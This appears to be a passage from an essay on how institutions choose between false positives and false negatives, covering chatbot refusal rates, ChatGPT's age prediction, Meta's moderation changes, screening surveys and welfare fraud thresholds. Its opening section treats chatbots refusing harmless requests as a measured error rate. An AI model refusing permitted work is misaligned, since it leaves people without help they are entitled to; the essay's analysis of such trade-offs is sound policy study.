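Companies that run chatbots and social networks make the same choice for hundreds of millions of people. A chatbot produces a false positive when it refuses a harmless request and a false negative when it helps with a harmful one. AI companies often report both rates in the system cards they publish with new models, but the rates alone give little indication of how many wrongful refusals a company would accept to prevent one harmful response.

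Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, it gives 10 harmful answers and refuses 19,980 harmless requests. By the same reasoning as for the welfare office, its developer could think a harmful answer is as bad as 20 needless refusals, or as bad as 97,000. To narrow this down, a card would need to show results at several settings and separate the harms by severity, because a developer wouldn't use the same ratio for rude jokes as for nerve agents.

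When ChatGPT's age prediction system isn't sure whether a user is an adult, it gives them the under-18 version. OpenAI evidently thinks that treating a child as an adult is worse than treating an adult as a child, but "not sure" doesn't specify how much worse. If it means a 10% chance that the user is a child, OpenAI is treating the first mistake as 9 times as bad as the second. If it means a 40% chance, the ratio is 1.5. An adult who can easily prove their age loses less from a mistake, so a better appeals process would justify a more cautious threshold.

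Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, when it said it would accept missing more harmful posts in order to remove fewer innocent ones. In its integrity report for the first quarter of that year, Meta said enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

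Nobody can calculate a ratio from these figures, because one counts mistaken removals and the other counts views. A fall in mistaken removals doesn't show that Meta's judgement improved. If a company removes half as many posts and gets the same share of them wrong, it will make half as many mistaken removals. To show the trade-off for users, Meta would have to publish how many mistaken removals it avoided and how many more harmful posts it left up as a result.

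### Unstable answers

A sceptic could say that the surveys make stated ratios useless. Garrett and Mitchell note that, in a long-running national survey that made people choose which trial error was worse, 74% said wrongful convictions. Only 25% said so when "equally bad" was an option. In Boone and colleagues' study, 47 people at first accepted the enhanced scan for cancer however many false positives it produced, but 16 changed their minds when the researchers stressed the harms. Views may also change over time. Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt, in *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice*, discuss what declining public acceptance of Blackstone's ratio means for the law.

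Some of this instability is less serious than it looks. Among people in Garrett and Mitchell's surveys who thought one error was worse, 64% chose wrongful convictions. That is close to 74%, so the forced choice mostly hid the people who had no preference. "Equally bad" remained the most common answer across crimes from murder to drunk driving. The 16 people who changed their minds about the scan had learned or noticed something relevant, so their second answers are better evidence than their first. Anyone running such a survey should explain the harms before asking for a number, then ask again in a different way.

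An unstated ratio is no steadier than a stated one. British police chiefs raised their face-search threshold and reversed the decision a month later, and mock jurors who saw the same evidence convicted at very different rates. In Philadelphia, people could at least see that the ratio had changed and find out why. The sceptic's argument is a reason not to treat a survey result as exact, but it doesn't justify going back to an unexplained threshold.

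A rough ratio is often enough. Berk and colleagues found that varying the ratio from 7 to 12 didn't change the forecasts enough to worry the people who would use them. A bowel scan that added 500 false positives per extra cancer detected would be acceptable to both the median patient and the median professional in Boone's study. At 2,000 they would disagree, and a health service would have to decide which group's answer to use.

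### Averaging people who disagree

Boone and colleagues combined the two groups' answers into one median of 2,250 false positives per cancer, weighting patients and professionals equally. That figure is almost twice the professionals' median and about half the patients'. Giving patients more weight would have raised it. As with error rates, the combined figure depends on a decision about how much weight each group gets, and readers who see only the result can't tell what that decision was.

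In Dennison and colleagues' study, dividing the model's weight for a death by its weight for a false positive suggests that people would accept between 110 and 200 false positives to prevent one death. But this figure averages a large group that would mostly accept screening even with no benefits and a smaller group that weighed the numbers carefully. A health service that designed a programme around 150 might satisfy neither group.

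In screening, each person can decide whether to have the test, and perhaps how sensitive it should be. The health service still has to choose which tests to pay for, but it doesn't have to make all patients accept the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

Welfare offices, police forces and social networks can't let a suspect choose the threshold for his own case. The people who benefit from catching offenders are also often not the ones who are falsely accused. Suppose that 90 of a town's 100 residents never claim benefits and think a missed fraud is as bad as 20 false accusations, while the ten who do claim think it is as bad as two. The median is 20 and the mean is 18.2. Using either would put the threshold at about a 5% probability of fraud, although the claimants would have chosen 33% and every false accusation will fall on them.

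Averaging preferences can therefore repeat the problem of averaging harms, most clearly when a minority bears the errors. The town should publish the two groups' answers separately and look for a threshold that both could accept. If there isn't one, its elected council should choose and give its reasons, within a limit on false accusations that the majority's preferences can't override. The council could instead give the claimants' answers more weight, but it would have to defend that weight, which is no easier to agree on than the ratio.
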